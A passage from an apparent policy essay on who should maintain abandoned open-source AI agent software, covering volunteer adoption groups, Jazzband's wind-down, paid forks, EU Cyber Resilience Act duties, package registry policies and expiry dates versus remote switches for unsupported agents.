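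Many packages are too small to interest a foundation. Zimmermann (2020), in *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations*, examined about 50,000 packages used by at least two active projects with different owners. About a third belonged to organisations with two or more public members. Only a third of the rest had two or more people with access to the repository. About 45% of the packages therefore probably depended on one person. The true share may be higher, because some of the people with access could not publish a release.

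Programmers in several languages have formed groups to adopt such packages. Each package has one main maintainer, so everyone knows who should answer a report, but the group owns the repository. If the maintainer stops replying, another member can step in, and the group can appoint a successor without the maintainer's permission. One early group, elm-community, began in 2015 after a widely used package for the Elm language had gone two months without a reply from its author. A trivial patch that the package needed to work with the new version of Elm had remained unmerged.

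These groups work only if the people who run them are responsive. Zimmermann found that ReasonML-community took almost a year to host a fork of a very popular package after its author stopped responding. That would be too slow for an agent framework, since attackers exploited flaws in Langflow and PraisonAI within a day of disclosure.

Jazzband had a similar weakness on a larger scale, because everyone who joined could change the code. Jannis Leidel started it more than ten years ago to make maintenance less stressful, and it grew to 3,135 members and 84 projects. On 14 March 2026, Jazzband (2026) announced that it was closing. Leidel wrote that a flood of AI-generated contributions had made it unsafe to give every new member that much access.

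Jazzband had also depended too heavily on Leidel. Thousands of people could write a fix, but Leidel alone approved every project transfer, new project lead and change of PyPI permissions. Leidel admits to having become "a single point of failure for 71 projects". In 2021, Leidel presented a plan for a larger management team but did not carry it out. Volunteers offered to help but later stepped back, which Leidel attributes to the lack of a structure to support them.

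Jazzband's *Wind-Down Plan* (2026) schedules project transfers for June to December 2026 and the organisation's archiving for early 2027. Jazzband plans to give project leads ownership of their PyPI packages before it turns off its own release credentials. This careful approach avoids leaving packages that nobody can update. But a project that moves to its lead's personal account may again depend on one person, and Jazzband will archive any project without an active lead or a willing recipient.

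Projects for the web framework Django can move to Django Commons, which has five administrators for 15 active projects. Leidel knows of no equivalent for other Python packages, such as pip-tools, which has 23 million downloads a month.

A group that adopts agent code should let many people propose changes but only a few publish them. It also needs to vet those few people carefully, because an attacker like Jia Tan would look like an ideal volunteer.

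### Paid maintenance of abandoned code

Some companies sell fixes for abandoned software. Chainguard's programme, EmeritOSS, creates a public fork of an abandoned project, updates its dependencies and publishes new releases. It started with Kaniko, Ingress NGINX and Kubeapps, and a month later Chainguard announced ten more projects in *Fork yeah*. For Ingress NGINX, Chainguard also offers container images with an agreed time limit for repairs (*Fork Yeah*), a funded commitment that volunteer groups usually lack.

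The service is well suited to problems like the NGINX flaw in May 2026, where a fix already existed and someone only had to include it. It may be less suitable for a flaw in an agent's own permission check, because repairing that requires someone who knows the original design. Chainguard does not promise to proactively address community issues or proposed changes. It has delivered fixes for known vulnerabilities in Kaniko, but its description of the programme emphasises dependency updates more.

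The main weakness is that the fixes don't reach everyone. Chainguard publishes the source code for free but charges for ready-to-run images. A company can pay for the images and a skilled programmer can build them from the source code, but someone who installed an agent with a single command from a tutorial will probably do neither.

### Who should pay for a quick response?

According to Jazzband, 60% of maintainers are unpaid. Many volunteers fix flaws quickly, but nobody can reasonably require them to answer within two days while they are on holiday or busy at work.

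The companies that build agents can afford to help. It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support* lists membership fees of $200,000 for each of 18 gold members and $10,000 for each of 23 silver members. Those fees total $3.83 million, excluding the eight platinum members. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that another 97 companies had signed up by February 2026. However, the foundation did not set aside any of this money for vulnerability response in its launch announcement.

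A shared response team might cost about $1 million a year, as much as five gold memberships. This estimate uses invented numbers. Suppose that 50 small frameworks each receive two credible reports a month, and that each report takes eight hours to assess, the top of Robinson's range. The team would need 800 hours a month, or about five full-time employees at $200,000 a year each. It would answer every researcher, but would still need help from each project's developers with difficult fixes.

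Governments could also contribute, as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency does by funding work on widely used open-source software. Public money suits code that many people need and no company wants to own, provided the funding lasts until another steward is ready.

### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) gives "steward" a narrower legal meaning. An open-source software steward must be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, other than the software's manufacturer. It must give sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use, and keep that software viable. Support can include hosting the code or steering its development, so a foundation that looks after a popular agent framework would probably qualify.

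Stewards have to cooperate with regulators on request and adopt a documented security policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities. To the extent that they take part in development, they also have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must also report severe incidents that affect the systems they provide to developers. According to OpenSSF's guide for stewards, they may not put the CE mark, the EU's label for compliant products, on the software they support.

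The European Commission says that regulators cannot fine stewards for breaking the Act. This is sensible, because the threat of a large fine might lead a small foundation to drop a risky project. But it also means users can't rely on fines to make a slow steward respond.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act's first provisions take effect in September 2026 and the full Act in December 2027, according to *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations* (2026), a guide by the law firm BCLP. The early provisions include the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, which Negosanti's *EU CRA and Open Source* (2024) also places in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's legal database notes that the Act has changed since its adoption, so anyone with duties under it should check the current text.

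The heaviest duties fall on companies that sell products containing the code:

| Who | Position under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells an accounting product with an open-source agent inside | Manufacturer | Check the components it uses, handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period, report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| A foundation that sustains the agent for commercial use | Steward | Adopt a security policy, cooperate with regulators, make some reports |
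| A developer who publishes the agent alone and earns nothing from it | Neither | None |
| A volunteer who sends patches to someone else's project | Neither | None |
| A company that substantially changes the product and sells the result | Manufacturer | The manufacturer's duties for the changed part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security |

If the lone developer in this example stops work, the accounting company still has to deal with flaws in its own product. It can repair the agent, replace it or pay someone else to maintain it. The company therefore has a good reason to support the developer before they leave. The Act makes such support easier, because donations without a profit motive do not turn a project into a commercial activity.

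People who installed the same agent directly from PyPI have no such protection. The developer does not count as a manufacturer, because they do not monetise the software, or as a steward, because a steward must be a legal person. A foundation can stop being a steward if it no longer gives the project sustained support. Therefore, no one may have a legal duty to fix an abandoned project, even if thousands of people still use it.

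Free software can still count as commercial if its owner uses it to make money from other services. A company like the one behind Roo Code, which offered a free extension alongside paid online services, could therefore count as a manufacturer under the Act. Once the Act applies in full, such a manufacturer would have to handle vulnerabilities throughout the product's support period, which would make it much harder to stop at 25 days' notice.

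The Act also requires importers and distributors to warn users, as far as possible, if they learn that a manufacturer has ceased operations and can no longer meet its obligations. This could help when a company goes bankrupt, but it would not cover a company that stays in business and drops one product.

### What package registries can do

After a maintainer has left, a registry is often the only organisation that can still change what users download. A maintainer who disappears won't mark a project as archived. PEP 792, the proposal behind PyPI's status markers, would let PyPI do so, for example if the owner failed to answer a serious vulnerability report for several months. Installers would then need to show the status prominently, including when an agent installs a connector in the background.

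Registries can also transfer a name to a new maintainer. Zimmermann describes how CPAN, the registry for Perl, lets its administrators do this after a volunteer has tried hard to reach the old maintainer and publicly announced the plan. CPAN's guidance informally suggests waiting a year. CRAN, the registry for the statistics language R, declares some packages orphaned and then accepts requests to take them over. PyPI's comparable policy, PEP 541, does not allow a transfer against the wishes of an owner PyPI can reach. The policy could help if a maintainer disappeared, but not if a company like the one behind Roo Code still answered its email and refused to hand over a name.

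A transfer carries the same risk as the event-stream handover because, as Zimmermann warns, people may install an update without realising that the package has changed owner. Registries could reduce this risk by making installers stop at the first release from a new owner and ask for confirmation. Some users would approve it without thinking, but automated systems would not fetch the new code until a person had looked at it.

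Some registries include the author's account name in every package name. This prevents a stranger from taking over a name, but a successor then has to publish under a different one. For agent code, an organisation's name would be better, because the package could keep its name when maintainers change.

PyPI could also quarantine an abandoned agent if attackers are exploiting a critical flaw in it but, as with PraisonAI, this would not protect people who already run it. Quarantine should therefore remain mainly a tool against malware.

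Trusted Publishing, which LiteLLM adopted after the March attack, makes a maintainer's departure safer because there is no permanent token to leave behind. It also makes handovers easier, because if a foundation owns the repository and its release system, the right to publish stays with the foundation when a developer leaves. Jazzband's release system couldn't support Trusted Publishing. Projects that use it still need to protect the repository well, as LiteLLM's October attack showed.

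### Should anyone be able to switch off unsupported agents?

Notices and registry markers help only people who see them. Developers could instead build a remote switch into an agent so that a steward could disable old copies. If attackers exploited a flaw after the final release, the switch would protect even users who had forgotten the agent was running. The closure of the model service run by Roo Code's company had a similar effect on people whose agents depended on it.

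However, a remote switch would give its owner dangerous power. An attacker who stole it could stop thousands of agents at once and demand money to restart them. A company could disable a free version to sell a paid one, or a government could order the steward to cut off users in another country. The switch could also outlast the steward. If each agent checked a website for permission to run, a stranger could buy the expired domain and control every remaining copy.

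A sudden shutdown can do harm even when the steward means well. If Kubernetes had disabled every copy of Ingress NGINX, many websites would have gone offline. The invoice agent could stop for a few days without much trouble, but an agent that monitors a hospital's computers for faults might be needed at any hour.

An expiry date stored inside the agent would provide much of the benefit with less risk. Suppose each release of the invoice agent expires 12 months after it comes out. If the maintainers disappear, their last release still expires without anyone having to act. The agent then shows its owner a notice that it no longer receives fixes and turns off auto-approval, so the owner must approve each command or message. The owner can restore the old settings on their own machine.

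This would work after silent abandonment, when no maintainer is left to post a notice or use a remote switch. It would not help with a critical flaw that appears a month after the last release, and an agent that runs overnight might wait until morning for approval. A busy maintainer might also publish empty releases to extend the date. Even so, an agent with fewer permissions is safer than one that keeps full access indefinitely because nobody removed it.

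For emergencies, a steward could add a remote signal that can only reduce an agent's permissions, never install code or read data. It should need approval from two separate organisations, such as the steward and a registry, and users should be able to refuse it in advance or reverse it locally. These limits would make it less effective than a full switch, but much less useful to an attacker. The expiry date is the better default because nobody has to keep control of other people's machines.

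### Matching stewards to projects

The right steward depends mainly on who relies on the code, how easily they could replace it and how much it can access.

| Kind of project | Most suitable steward | What the steward should add |
|---|---|---|
| Sample code from a large company | The company that published it | A final patched release, and a registry notice that names any unfixed flaws |
| A commercial agent with an active owner | The company | A public promise of long notice and critical fixes after support ends |
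| A very popular independent agent | Its own foundation | Several people with release rights who do not all work for one sponsor |
| A protocol or framework that many companies build on | A large shared foundation | Paid security staff, hired before the volunteers are exhausted |
| A small connector or plugin with committed users | A volunteer group that adopts packages | Several administrators, and release rights for only a few vetted people |
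| An abandoned tool that companies need time to replace | A paid maintenance company | Free, ready-to-install fixes for critical flaws, and a date by which users should move |
| An abandoned agent with broad access and no willing maintainer | No lasting steward; the registry marks it as archived | Advice to uninstall it, and an expiry date built in before the maintainers left |
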